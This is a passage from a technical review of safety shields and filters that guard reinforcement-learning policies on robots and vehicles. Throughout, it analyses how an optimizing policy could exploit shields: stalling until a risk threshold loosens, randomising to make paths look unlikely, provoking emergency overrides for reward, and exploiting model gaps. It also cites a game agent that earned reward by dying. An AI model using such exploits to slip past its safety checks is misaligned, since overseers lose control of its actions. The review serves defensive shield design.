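
Recent learned filters for robots often rely on a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a short code and predicts how the code changes after each action. The filter uses these predictions to check proposed actions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a failure of this method in a simulation where a car must avoid two regions. The world model's training data contained no examples of the car entering one of them. When the car was heading into that region, the model predicted that it would jump to a safe place outside, so the filter rated a fatal course as safe.

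The compressed code can also lack information the filter needs. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) cites findings that a network can learn to predict its own next code perfectly while discarding every unstable motion of the system. A proof about the code then doesn't hold for the robot. For walking robots, *Shield-Loco* (2026) describes earlier learned filters as strong in the conditions they were trained on but vulnerable outside them.

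These findings concern how learned filters err, but the Road Runner run is more direct evidence of how quickly a policy trained for reward would find those errors.

Wu and colleagues report a partial counterexample, in which four-legged robots trained for a touchdown game learned policies that they describe as cooperating with the filter. That filter was also learned. It searches for the nearest action that a neural network rates as safe, and uses a learned fallback controller if it finds none. The reward may explain the difference. A robot that got an unsafe action past the filter could lose the game, whereas the Road Runner agent earned points by dying. If this explanation is right, learned shields are least reliable when reward and safety conflict strongly, which is when designers most need them.

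### Harms that the rule does not name

Even a perfect model doesn't help with a harm that the rule omits. According to the "nearest unblocked strategy" argument, optimizers will tend to find such harms. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes a case in which X is the best option by the system's own criterion and designers add a penalty meant to exclude everything like X. The next-best option may then be X', the option most similar to X that doesn't trigger the penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that X' may be just as dangerous.

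Suppose the vehicle is an open flatbed truck, and its policy earns a point for each crate that reaches a loading dock at the wall. Without a shield, the policy learns to ram the dock so that the crates slide off. The designers add a shield that forbids the truck to touch the wall. The policy may now drive up at full speed and leave the braking to the shield. Friction with a coefficient of 0.4 can slow a crate by at most 0.4 × 9.8 = 3.9 m/s², but the truck brakes at 5 m/s². When the fallback controller brakes, the crates therefore slide forward and smash into the dock as before, even though the truck never touches the wall. If the designers then forbid hard braking with a load, a sharp turn beside the dock might work nearly as well.

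As with the edge of the recoverable set, the argument is strongest when the options differ by degree, because good alternatives then tend to be actions that the rule only just allows. Otherwise the next-best option may be quite different, such as unloading the crates properly.

The argument has less force against a rule about physical states. "The truck must not touch the wall" covers speeding, skidding, late braking and any other way of reaching the wall, including ways nobody has thought of. If the shield's model is sound, no neighbouring strategy for hitting the wall remains. The argument applies to rules that list forbidden behaviours, such as "no ramming", and to rules that cover a narrower hazard than the one people care about. The second Road Runner exploit was close to the first, but it is a different case because the rule covered every death on the first level and the blocker failed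 to detect one kind.

Designers could widen the truck's rule to say that no crate may hit the wall. The rule would still describe physical states, but the shield's model would now need each crate's position and its grip on the truck bed, which the designers could leave out as irrelevant to safety under the original rule. Adding a hazard to the rule therefore often means enlarging the model, and the new parts can be wrong too. For example, an unknown friction coefficient would be the same kind of abstraction gap as the worn brakes.

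### Shields for every plausible model

When the hazard is known but the model is uncertain, designers can build the shield for a whole set of models. A fixed margin does this crudely, by assuming one worse value everywhere. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead use data to calculate a set of possible probabilities for each action, chosen so that all the sets contain the true values with high confidence. They then treat safety as a game. The agent chooses actions, and an adversary chooses the probabilities from the sets. Let β(s) be an upper bound on the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state from s. It is 1 in an unsafe state, and elsewhere it must satisfy

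β(s) ≥ min over actions of (max over allowed probabilities of the expected β(s')).

The shield uses these bounds to keep the risk below a chosen limit whatever the adversary does. (Shields that permit some risk raise a separate problem, which is how a policy spends it.)

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this shield permits exactly the policies that are safe for every model in the set, whereas earlier shields for such sets were sound but also rejected many safe policies. In their experiments, the reward agents could earn recovered as more samples shrank the sets. In the brake example, 300 clean tests leave failure rates of up to about 1% in the set, and lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests.

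This approach deals with search much better than a low average error rate does. If the set contains the true model, the guarantee covers every policy, including one trained to defeat the shield. But a confidence of 99% means that the data have a 1% chance of producing a shield whose set misses the true model, not that 1 trip in 100 is unprotected. Such a shield may have a gap on every trip, and a policy could learn to use it each time. The guarantee also covers only the system that produced the data, so it no longer holds if the brakes later wear out.

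Goodall and Belardinelli's shield learns the system's dynamics with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. Its guarantee still depends on a fallback controller, a set of states in which that controller is known to be safe, and a bound on outside disturbances, all of which the designers must supply. To predict several steps ahead, the shield approximates the spread of possible states with a bell curve of the same mean and variance. A policy could in principle benefit from states where extreme outcomes are more common than the bell curve implies, though none of their experiments shows this.

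### Shields for every plausible state

The same idea works for hidden states and faulty sensors. Carr and colleagues keep a list of every state the system could be in, given all past actions and observations. The shield allows an action only if it is safe from every state on the list. Take a vehicle that can brake at 5 m/s² on a dry road but only 3.5 m/s² on a wet one. If the shield can't rule out a wet road, then at 20 m/s it must reserve

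2.015 + 20.3² / 7 = 60.9 m

for full acceleration, compared with 43.2 m on a road known to be dry. An observation that rules out a wet road gives the policy 17.7 m more room. The policy therefore gains from any place where the sensor wrongly reports a dry road, and the guarantee depends on that sensor.

*Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) allows for false readings by an attacker who knows the whole system, including the defence, but can corrupt only a limited number of sensors. If at most one distance sensor is false, a shield with three sensors can find the true distance, because at least two of them will agree. If it has two sensors, reading 50 m and 44 m, either could be right, so the shield has to be safe for both distances. If it has only one sensor, any distance is possible.

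The computation needed to check every combination of sensors grows quickly. If 5 of 20 sensors may give false readings, there are 15,504 ways to choose the 15 to trust. Tan and colleagues avoid most of this work by calculating one bound that covers all the plausible states. The bound can be calculated fast enough for real-time control, but it rejects some safe actions. They also offer a slower version that rejects fewer.

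Camera systems need another method, because a tiny change to an image can greatly change a neural network's estimate. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) calculates at every step how far off the estimate could be if an attacker changed each input by no more than a fixed amount. The filter then requires the action to be safe for every state in that range, or chooses the action with the best worst case. In a simulation of an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s, small changes to the camera images steered an unfiltered aircraft off the runway, while the filtered one stayed on it.

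In a second test, a vehicle worked out its position from its distances to four landmarks. A standard filter that treated the estimate as correct failed under attack, while GUARDIAN kept every test run safe. The attack did more damage where the landmarks gave poorer information, and GUARDIAN was more cautious there. In a simpler comparison, a filter that assumed the same error everywhere gave up usable space even where the readings were good. Another filter that adjusted itself was less cautious but crossed the safety limit.

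These attacks come from outside, but an optimizing policy that cannot alter the sensor readings may still be able to drive to places where they are poor. GUARDIAN's method covers that case as long as the estimation error stays within the assumed bound. Its main drawback is the amount of computation it needs, because it prepares its safety calculation on a grid that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Its proof is also limited to systems with a single control input.

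### Checking the model during operation

A shield can also test its model as it runs. Seo and colleagues train several networks to predict the next code and measure how much they disagree. If all of them predict the same random spread, the system is merely noisy. If they make confident but different predictions, the model lacks data. The filter then treats high disagreement as a failure in its own right. With ℓ as the ordinary safety score, negative in a failure, u as the disagreement, ε as its limit and κ as a positive weight, the new score is

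min { ℓ, κ(ε − u) }.

It is negative if the model predicts a failure or if its predictions are too uncertain to trust. This is the opposite of Waga and colleagues' choice, because the filter steers the robot away from the unfamiliar. In tests that included a robot arm playing the block-stacking game Jenga, the filter prevented failures that the training data covered poorly, but it also ruled out unfamiliar actions that may have been safe.

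Seo and colleagues had no labelled examples of unfamiliar situations, so they set ε using only familiar ones. This gives a statistical guarantee that the filter recognizes most familiar situations as familiar, which limits false alarms, but no guarantee about what share of dangerous unfamiliar situations it catches. If all the networks make the same wrong prediction, their disagreement is low and the filter misses the error. A policy that earns reward in such a situation could learn to return to it.

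*When World Models Lie* (2026) compares each prediction with later sensor readings. When recent errors are larger, the filter considers a wider range of states, and it evaluates each action by the worst state in that range. The filter can therefore allow more actions while the model is predicting well.

Such a check works only if the error shows up before it matters. Suppose the vehicle's brakes have lost a tenth of their force at every setting. A driver who brakes gently now and then reveals this early, because the vehicle slows less than the model predicts. The fastest policy accelerates all the way to the switching line, so it first uses the brakes in the emergency stop, when it is too late to leave more room. The shield could brake hard for a moment early in each trip, which would take less than a second but might miss a fault that appears only at high speed. The policy wouldn't learn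 to do this by itself, because the test takes time and so reduces its reward, so the designers would have to build the test into the shield.

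## Using up the risk that a probabilistic shield permits

Even with a correct model and a complete rule, a shield can be useless if it forbids every action that might end in harm. Suppose the vehicle's brakes fail once in a million stops. Every trip towards the wall then carries some risk, so an absolute shield would keep the vehicle parked. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2020) that sometimes no policy satisfies an absolute rule. In other systems, such a rule leaves the policy very little freedom. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), Heck, Macák and colleagues tested an absolute shield in a simulated corridor with slippery cells and a pit. The shield allowed only 2% of the actions of an agent that optimized only its reward.

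Probabilistic shields permit a small probability of harm. If taking risks earns reward, the best permitted policy will use up this allowance, just as the best policy under a limit on average harm will reach that limit. Some probabilistic shields also let a policy far exceed the allowance, even when every probability in the shield's model is correct.

### Separate checks on each step

The simplest probabilistic shield allows any action whose risk is below a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 1% and a policy takes a 1% risk at each of 100 independent steps, the probability of at least one harm is

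1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

Keeping the total risk below 1% over 100 steps would require a threshold of about 0.01% per step. If the system runs indefinitely, no fixed threshold above zero is low enough, so the risk allowed at each step has to shrink over time. *RECREG* (2026) proves that if these allowances add up to at most ε, the total risk is also at most ε, provided that the fallback controller alone would stay within ε from every starting state. For example, the shield could allow half of ε at the first step, a quarter at the second and so on, but it would then allow only about 1/2,000 of ε at the eleventh.

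Jansen and colleagues proposed a shield that compares actions with one another. For each action a, let val(a) be the probability of eventual harm if the policy takes a now and makes the safest possible choices from then on. Let optval be the value for the safest action available. Their δ-shield allows a if

δ × val(a) ≤ optval,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 1, it allows only the safest actions, and at δ = 0, it allows everything. At δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one.

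Because the test is relative, the shield always leaves the policy at least one action. It also allows more risk when even the safest action is risky. If the safest action has a 30% risk, an action with a 60% risk passes at δ = 0.5. But if some action has no risk, the shield blocks every action that has any, for all δ above 0.

The shield is weak because val(a) assumes that the policy will make the safest choices later. At the next step, the policy can take another risk, which the shield again evaluates as if it were the last. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices may break the safety rule with high probability.

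Heck and colleagues illustrate this with three states that the system passes through in order. In each of the first two, the policy chooses between a harmless action and one with a 10% chance of immediate harm. In the third, it has only one action, which also has a 10% chance of harm. The total risk depends on how many of the optional risks the policy takes:

- none: 0.1;
- one: 1 − 0.9² = 0.19;
- both: 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

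At δ = 0.5, the shield compares 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.095 with 0.1 in the first state and allows the risky action. It makes the same comparison in the second state and allows the risky action again. The shield allows each action separately, but together they raise the total risk from 0.1 to 0.271.

Adjusting δ doesn't solve the problem, because any δ up to about 0.53 allows both risky actions and any higher value blocks both. If the limit on total risk is 0.2, the policy could safely take either risk but not both, so whether the shield should allow the risky action in the second state depends on what the policy did in the first. A δ-shield can't account for this because it uses only the current state.

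A δ-shield can allow a single action that exceeds the risk limit. If the limit is 10% and the safest action has a risk of exactly 10%, a shield with δ = 0.5 also allows an action with a 20% risk. Heck and colleagues prove that for every δ strictly between 0 and 1, there are systems where the shield allows a choice that no safe policy would make, and others where it blocks actions even though no policy could exceed the limit.

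### The impossibility theorem

A shield with memory can do better, but Heck and colleagues prove that it can't always meet two requirements at once. The first is that every policy should be safe once the shield has corrected it, meaning that its total probability of harm is within the limit. The second is that the shield should never change a policy that was already safe. An absolute shield can meet both when the limit is zero, but for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a system with only five states in which no shield can.

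In one example, the risk limit is 50%. From the starting state, the system moves left or right with equal probability. On either side, the policy can choose a harmless action, which leads to a safe final state, or a harmful one, which leads to certain harm. A policy that chooses the harmful action on only one side has a total risk of 50%, so it is safe under this limit, but choosing it on both sides raises the risk to 100%.

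Suppose the system has moved left and the policy proposes the harmful action. The shield must decide without knowing what the policy would have done if the system had moved right.

- If the shield blocks the action, it changes the policy that is harmful only on the left, which was safe.
- If the shield allows the action, it has to block the harmful action on the right, because otherwise a policy that is harmful on both sides would reach 100%. But then it changes the policy that is harmful only on the right, which was also safe.

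Either way, the shield breaks one of the requirements. For limits other than 50%, the proof adds a random step at the start.

A better model or a faster computer wouldn't remove the obstacle, because the shield lacks the necessary information. It observes only the run that happened, but a limit on probability concerns all the runs that were possible. The theorem covers shields that have the whole history and the probabilities with which the policy chose each action, but have no information about what the policy would do in other situations.

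### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Heck and colleagues then describe shields that keep one requirement and weaken the other. Their optimistic shield assumes that the policy would have acted as safely as possible on every path that the system did not take. It keeps a running total of the extra risk on the path that it did take. Let V(s) be the lowest achievable probability of eventual harm from state s. Let Q(s, d) be that probability if the policy makes choice d in s and the safest choices afterwards. The incurred risk after steps 0 to t is

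Σ Pr(path up to step k) × (Q(s_k, d_k) − V(s_k)), summed over k = 0, ..., t.

The shield allows a choice as long as the incurred risk is no more than the limit minus V for the starting state. Otherwise, it restricts the policy to the safest actions.

In the three-state example with a limit of 0.2, the budget is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The first risky action uses 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09 of the budget, so the shield allows it. The system survives that action with probability 0.9, so the second risky action would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081. The total of 0.171 would exceed the budget, so the shield blocks the second action and the risk of harm stays at 0.19.

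The optimistic shield never changes a safe policy, but its safety guarantee is weaker. It ensures only that the choices executed on any single path are ones that some safe policy could have made. A policy can exploit this by making each path unlikely. For example, it might toss a coin in the first state to decide whether to take the risk, and always take the risk in the second. Its incurred risk is 0.0855 on one path and 0.09 on the other, so the shield allows all its choices, even though the total risk is 0.2305, above the limit of 0.2.

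The formula also allows much greater risk. Suppose the limit is 1% and a risk-free policy exists. A policy chooses between two harmless actions by coin toss seven times, then takes an action that is certain to cause harm. Each of the 128 paths has a probability of about 0.8%, so the shield counts an incurred risk of only 0.8% on each. It allows the harmful action every time, so the true risk is 100%. Heck and colleagues did not test this strategy, but nothing in their shield prevents it.

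The pessimistic shield assumes the opposite, that the policy would have acted as dangerously as possible on every other path. It permits a risk only after the policy has acted safely enough on the current path to offset that assumed danger. In the three-state example with a limit of 0.2, the shield lets a policy take the risk in the second state if it was certain to take the harmless action in the first. It doesn't let the policy take the risk in the first state and be careful afterwards, even though the total risk is 0.19 in either order.

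This shield makes every policy safe, including randomized ones, and it blocks a choice only if some unsafe policy could have behaved the same way so far. Such a policy nearly always exists, so the shield is very restrictive. In all of Heck and colleagues' experiments, it allowed almost exactly the same share of actions as the absolute shield.

### Dividing up a fixed budget

Between these extremes are saturated shields, which make every policy safe and could not allow any further policy without losing that guarantee. In the left-right system, one saturated shield allows the harmful action on the left and never on the right, and another does the reverse. Others split the budget, allowing the harmful action with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right, which keeps the total at

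0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5.

Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists. A worst-case policy can use the whole risk budget of such a shield but can't exceed it. However, the shield changes some safe policies, because its division of the budget rules out other divisions.

The policy can also divide the budget itself if it does so in advance. In the design of Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the state includes a safety level q, which is the largest probability of harm that the policy may still cause. With each action, the policy declares the level q(s') that it will have in every possible next state s'. The shield accepts the declaration only if the average doesn't exceed the current level:

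Σ P(s' | s, a) × q(s') ≤ q.

Each declared level must be at least as high as the unavoidable risk in that state. In the left-right system, a policy with a level of 0.5 could declare 1 on the left and 0 on the right. If the system then moves right, the shield blocks the harmful action.

This avoids the impossibility theorem because the policy supplies the information that the shield lacked. Every policy that acts on the current state and level keeps the total risk within the limit, and finding the best safe policy becomes an ordinary search for the best policy under the shield. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues later used the same kind of budget in a shield for sets of plausible models.

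Even when total risk stays within the limit, the policy can choose who bears it. The policy that declares a risk of 1 on the left and 0 on the right causes harm on every run that goes left. If the two sides are two neighbourhoods, the left one suffers all the harm even though the policy meets the overall limit of 50%. To protect both, a designer would need a separate limit for each. The risk budget also resets every episode, so the risk still adds up over many trips.

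### Shields that learn from the policy's proposals

Saturated shields are hard to compute directly, so Heck and colleagues build up a shield from choices that an agent has made or proposed. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then consider the recorded choices one at a time, each with the history that led to it. For each choice, they compute the highest risk that any policy could reach if the shield also allowed it. If that risk is within the limit, the shield allows the choice from then on. With more data, the shield approaches a saturated one.

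The order of the choices affects which ones the shield allows. In the left-right system, if the record begins with the harmful action on the left, that action uses up the whole risk budget. The shield then has to block the harmful action on the right, even if that action would earn far more reward. Heck and colleagues suggest using another shield to filter which choices enter the record early.

The record can come from the policy the shield guards. In the online version, the shield stays fixed during an episode, and the construction uses the policy's proposals to update it afterward. The shield blocks a new risky choice the first time the policy proposes it and may allow it from the next episode. Every episode is safe because a single shield covers every path the episode could take.

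It would seem more efficient to update the shield at every step, so that the policy needn't wait for permission. Heck and colleagues prove that this can admit unsafe policies. Consider the first episode in the left-right system, with a policy that is harmful on both sides:

1. If the system moves left, the policy proposes the harmful action there. Allowing this action alone gives a worst-case risk of 50%, so the updated shield allows it.
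2. If the system moves right instead, the policy has never made a proposal on the left. The update again considers one harmful action, finds a worst-case risk of 50%, and allows it.

Harm is therefore certain. Each updated shield would be safe if it had been in place from the start, but the path determines which one the policy faces. The 50% limit would hold only if the same shield were in force on both sides.

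Updating between episodes keeps the total within the limit, but the policy still influences which actions the shield later allows. A policy optimized over many episodes could gain by proposing a risky action, even though the shield will block it, to claim part of the budget before less rewarding choices use it up. Training that maximizes each episode's reward separately does not reward this, because the benefit comes in a later episode.

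Jansen and colleagues' δ-shield has a more direct version of this problem. When the agent stops making progress on its task, the shield lowers δ to allow more actions, then restores it once progress resumes. Lowering δ from 0.5 to 0.4, for example, raises the tolerated risk from 2 to 2.5 times that of the safest action. A policy could therefore learn to stall until the shield allows a risky action that earns more reward, and here it can benefit within the same episode. Jansen and colleagues used this mechanism in their experiments but did not examine whether agents learned to stall.

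### What agents did under probabilistic shields

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on four simulated tasks: the slippery corridor, a small and a large drone-delivery task with obstacles and other drones, and a power-management task in which a device serves requests before its battery runs out. The table gives results for the agent that optimized only reward. In each shield's column, the first number is the probability of harm and the second is the share of actions the shield allowed. The last column is for a shield built from a million recorded steps of the same agent.

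| Task and limit | Harm without a shield | Absolute | δ-shield | Optimistic | Built from records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 10% | 12.5% | 0% / 2% | 0% / 2% | 10.1% / 21% | 10.0% / 20% |
| Power management, 5% | 47.9% | 0% / 77% | 47.9% / about 100% | 16.1% / about 100% | 5.0% / 85% |
| Small drone task, 5% | 24.0% | 0% / 21% | 0.1% / 21% | 23.4% / 81% | 5.0% / 26% |
| Large drone task, 5% | 91.2% | 0% / 16% | 0% / 16% | 5.2% / 26% | 5.0% / 26% |

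The table uses an additive version of the δ-shield, which limits how much an action may add to the risk. The original version limits how many times riskier an action may be, and it behaved exactly like the absolute shield because every task could be done without risk. The additive version tended to be either as strict as the absolute shield or almost inactive. In the power-management task, it allowed nearly every action and left the risk at 47.9% whether the limit was 1%, 5% or 20%.

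The shield built from records kept the risk at the limit in all four rows. The online version, updated between episodes, came close, with risks between 4.7% and 5.0% where the limit was 5%. A shield can therefore keep risk within a probabilistic limit without blocking nearly every action, at least in tasks of this size. The online shield handled about 700 checks per second in its slowest task.

(The results for the optimistic shield come from simulated episodes of 50 steps. This probably explains why its risk in the power-management task is well below 47.9% even though it blocked almost nothing.)

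Heck and colleagues do not describe training any agent under a shield, so these results don't show what an agent would learn to do about one. Jansen and colleagues trained agents under their δ-shield in the arcade game Pac-Man and in a warehouse with several forklifts. In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the agent won 84% of its training games with the shield and 4% without it. With three ghosts, it won only 7% with the shield, which looked ten steps ahead and couldn't prevent the ghosts from surrounding the agent. But agents lost 500 points for being caught or for a collision in the warehouse, so they had little reason to use up the permitted risk. It remains untested whether an agent would learn a strategy like the seven coin tosses through training.

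An agent may not need to find it, though. Heck and colleagues also tested an agent that chose its actions at random. In the corridor, its risk was 73.3% without a shield and 73.1% under the optimistic shield, against a limit of 5%. Judging from the formula, this is probably because a random agent makes every path unlikely within a few steps, so the shield counts hardly any of its later risks. Reinforcement learning usually starts with nearly random behaviour, so an optimistic shield would probably do little to restrain a policy early in training. If risky actions earned reward, training might also favour policies that stay random, because the shield would restrict them less.

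## Exploiting when control switches and when it is handed back

A shield with a correct model and a sensible risk limit can still fail if it acts too late. It can also act in time at every step and still leave the task unfinished, because the policy's proposals largely determine how often control switches.

### How long a switch takes

Once the module approves an action, it can't switch control until the next check. Sensing, prediction, the decision and the response of the brakes then delay the switch. An approved action can therefore stay in effect for a full period between checks plus the longest switching delay.

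Let T be that total time. At 20 m/s, the vehicle can accelerate fully for T seconds and still stop if it has

20T + ½ × 3 × T² + (20 + 3T)² / 10 = 40 + 32T + 2.4T² metres.

With T = 0.1 s, this again gives 43.22 m. An unplanned delay of 0.1 s doubles T and, like a missed check, raises the required distance to 46.50 m. If the shield approved full acceleration at the 43.22 m line, the vehicle has 3.27 m too little room to stop and hits the wall at √(2 × 5 × 3.27) = 5.7 m/s, or 21 km/h.

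A policy that brakes early would tolerate this delay, but one that accelerates up to the line has no room for it. If 1 check in 10,000 is late at random, such a policy crashes about once in 10,000 trips, even if it never learns about delays.

*SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming robots with runtime assurance, handles this by checking further ahead. If the decision module runs every Δ seconds, it must account for everything the system could do within 2Δ under any controller. The first Δ covers the wait until the next check, and the second covers the time the fallback controller may need to start acting. With Δ = 0.1 s, the vehicle would switch at 46.50 m, early enough to allow for the delay. The safety proof assumes little about the policy, chiefly that its commands stay within a known range. A delay longer than one period would still break the guarantee.

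### Reachability computed at run time

The reachable set contains every state the system could get to within a given time. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) compute this set 20 times a second on a one-tenth-scale racing car. Their program assumes the car keeps applying the proposed action, and encloses all its possible positions in boxes that allow for sensor error and disturbances. If a box overlaps a wall, an obstacle or the predicted path of another car, the shield switches to the fallback controller.

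The first pass uses coarse time steps. If enough time remains, the program halves the step size and repeats the calculation. Each new pass takes about twice as long as the last and gives tighter boxes. Every pass overestimates where the car could go, so stopping after an early pass may cause a needless switch but not an unsafe approval.

The program must finish at least one pass, though. Musau and colleagues ran it on ordinary Linux, which does not guarantee deadlines, and accepted an occasional missed deadline in exchange for tighter boxes. Computing time can also depend heavily on the scene. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) reports that a reachability check took 5 to 11 ms per decision in a cruise-control simulation, but 876 ms for four aircraft following a leader past an obstacle. Adding a delay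 that long to the vehicle's 0.1 s period would increase the room it needs to 73.5 m.

A policy that gets more reward in crowded places might therefore face slow checks more often, although neither study tested this. Delays can also arise when the policy and the shield share a computer. A module can treat a late answer as a rejection, so slow checks reduce performance instead of safety.

The check's criterion matters as much as its speed. Musau and colleagues check for collisions within a fixed time, but not whether the fallback controller could still recover afterwards. Miller and colleagues give a three-state example in which this kind of check approves an action after which both controllers lead to harm. Looking further ahead doesn't help in general, because the path to harm in the example can be made longer too. A vehicle whose shield looked only 1 s ahead could accelerate at any distance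 above 21.5 m, although it needs 40 m to stop. Checking that the final state is in the recoverable set closes this gap.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* shows that a shield may need more lookahead on a real robot than in simulation. The shield had to keep a delivery robot within 1 m of its path while a fault reversed the policy's steering. Predicting one step of 0.05 s ahead was enough in a simulation that used the shield's own model, where the largest deviation was 0.98 m. On the physical robot, the same lookahead allowed deviations of up to 11.4 m. Predicting ten steps ahead still allowed three violations, while predicting fifteen kept every run within 0.69 m.

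The shield needed a longer lookahead because its model omitted effects such as wheel slip and motor delay. With the longer lookahead, it switched earlier, which made up for these omissions. Slow computation was not the cause, since decisions took 0.028 ms on average and at most 4.13 ms. The required horizon came from trials with one kind of fault, so the shield might need a longer one against a policy that searches for the worst moment to deviate.

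### When the policy gets control back

In the original simplex design, a rejected policy stayed disabled until a person re-enabled it. Phan and colleagues added a rule for automatic return in their Neural Simplex Architecture. Their forward switching condition, FSC(s, a), is true if action a would take the system out of the recoverable set. The reverse switching condition, RSC(s), is true if the policy may take over again in state s. For safety, they require

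RSC(s) implies not FSC(s, a), for every action a.

A return rule that only just meets this requirement can cause rapid alternation. Suppose a vehicle is on an open road with a speed limit of 20 m/s, its policy always proposes full acceleration, and the shield returns control at the first opportunity. At 19.8 m/s, one more step would take the vehicle to 20.1 m/s, so the fallback controller brakes it to 19.3 m/s. Full acceleration is then safe again, and the vehicle speeds up to 19.6 and then 19.9 m/s before the fallback controller brakes once more. Over time, it brakes fully at three of every eight checks, or almost four times a second. The vehicle never breaks the limit, but the ride would be very uncomfortable for passengers.

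Phan and colleagues therefore make the return rule stricter. In one version, the system must be well clear of the switching boundary before it regains control. Their simulated rover has a top speed of 0.8 m/s and loses control to the fallback if the next step would bring it within 0.41 m of an obstacle at that speed. It regains control only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, which rules out another switch for at least four steps. While in control, the fallback stops the rover, turns it to a random safe heading and drives it away.

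The other version simulates the policy for several steps and returns control if no forward switch would occur. This is less cautious than SOTER's rule, which requires the system to be safe for 2Δ under any controller, and it gives the policy some influence over the decision. The switching logic does not separately check the first action after a return, because the simulation has already checked the policy's behavior. That is sound for a policy that always acts the same way in the same state, but a policy that chooses at random, which the architecture also permits, might propose a different action from the one simulated. The delivery robot's algorithm also executes the policy's first action after a return without a separate check. A single unchecked action can do damage, and testing the actual proposal would prevent this with little extra computation.

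Musau and colleagues instead return control to the policy only after its proposals have been safe for 30 periods, or 1.5 s. A policy could meet this condition by proposing harmless actions while the fallback controller drives, and then return to risky ones. The forward check would still block the risky actions, but the policy could choose when to regain control.

### How alternation can cause instability

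Switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each is stable on its own. Suppose two numbers, p and q, describe a machine's error. In one step, controller A replaces p with 2q and sets q to zero. Controller B replaces q with 2p and sets p to zero. Either controller alone removes every error within two steps. Alternating between them, starting with B, gives

(1, 0) → (0, 2) → (4, 0) → (0, 8) → (16, 0),

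so the error doubles at every step.

If A is the policy's usual behaviour and B is the fallback controller, the policy can produce this alternating pattern by making every other proposal blatantly unsafe. The shield switches to B when it rejects a proposal and returns to A at the next acceptable one. The policy can therefore choose when the fallback controller acts, but not what it does.

A recoverable set still limits how large the error can get. Suppose the set contains the states with p between −5 and 5 and q between −10 and 10, and controller B keeps the error inside the set once it is there. The shield lets the error reach (0, 8), but A's next action would lead to (16, 0), so the shield rejects it and B reduces the error to zero. The policy can then start the pattern again, but it can't push the error out of the set.

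This protection holds whenever the fallback controller keeps the system in the set and the shield checks every action the policy executes. It does not cover quantities that the set doesn't limit, or damage that accumulates while the system stays inside the set. For example, constant reversals can wear out a motor even if every state is safe.

### Resting points and cycles

Filters that make the smallest safe correction have a related problem. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) describe how adding such a filter to a controller that would otherwise reach its goal from anywhere can create unwanted resting points, endless cycles or paths that run off to infinity. This can happen even though the system never leaves the safe set.

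A robot that always steers straight towards its goal can get stuck when the goal is on the far side of a wide wall. As the robot nears the wall, the filter removes the part of its command that points into the wall. If the robot is directly opposite the goal, this removes the whole command, and the robot stops there permanently. A robot that arrives slightly to one side may slide along the wall until it reaches the same point.

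Chen and colleagues reduce these effects by tuning the controller and the filter together. In simulated obstacle-avoidance tasks, this removed stable resting points, which attract the system from nearby. Some unwanted resting points are unavoidable. If an obstacle leaves a hole in the safe set, the best possible outcome may still include an unstable resting point, from which a small push sets the robot moving again. The method covers only linear systems with linear controllers, and it requires engineers to adjust the controller, whereas a simplex shield can treat the policy as a black box.

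### Earning reward from the fallback controller

A policy may gain from an override if the fallback controller can do something the policy can't. Suppose that, for the passengers' comfort, the designers limit the policy's own braking to 3 m/s² but let the fallback controller brake at 5 m/s². The 240 m trip to the wall takes 17.9 s if the policy does its own braking. If the policy proposes full acceleration throughout and leaves the braking to the fallback controller, the trip takes 16.0 s. At one point lost per second, the policy scores 1.9 points more on each trip by provoking an emergency stop.

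The designers have in effect let the policy use the stronger brakes by proposing an unsafe action. They could remove the incentive to make such proposals by giving both controllers the same limits or by penalizing the policy for interventions. A fallback controller that does part of the task could create the same incentive. For example, the rover's fallback might free it from a dead end that its policy had never learned to leave.

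In experiments, some policies have relied on the shield for safety, but it is unclear whether they do so because overrides earn more reward. Phan and colleagues trained policies to balance a pendulum, replacing each unsafe action with one from a fallback controller. In all 1,000 test runs, these policies proposed an action from which the fallback controller might not recover, typically within about 15 of a possible 500 steps. Policies trained with a penalty for such proposals never made one. The first group's training data included the replacement actions but not the rejected ones, so this looks like ordinary dependence on the shield rather than exploitation of it.

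The docking experiments are similarly ambiguous. The closest example is probably the four-legged robots that learned feints earlier in training when a filter steadied them, but the experiment did not test whether they had learned to trigger the filter.

### Safe behaviour without progress

Overrides can also prevent a system from doing its job. Suppose the vehicle is on an open road, and each override hands control to the fallback controller for at least 1.5 s. Full braking reduces its speed by up to 7.5 m/s in that time, which takes 2.5 s of full acceleration to regain. If the policy provokes an override more than once every 4 s, the vehicle loses speed faster than it can recover and eventually stops, even though the shield's guarantee holds throughout.

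The simulated hopping robot stayed upright but never moved forward, although its policy probably did not cause this. Its bonus for staying upright still shows how a policy could gain reward by seeking overrides. If a task gives most of its reward for survival, a policy can collect that reward by letting the fallback controller act indefinitely. A hostile policy could do the same to sabotage the task. None of these studies reports a policy that learned to seek overrides for either purpose.

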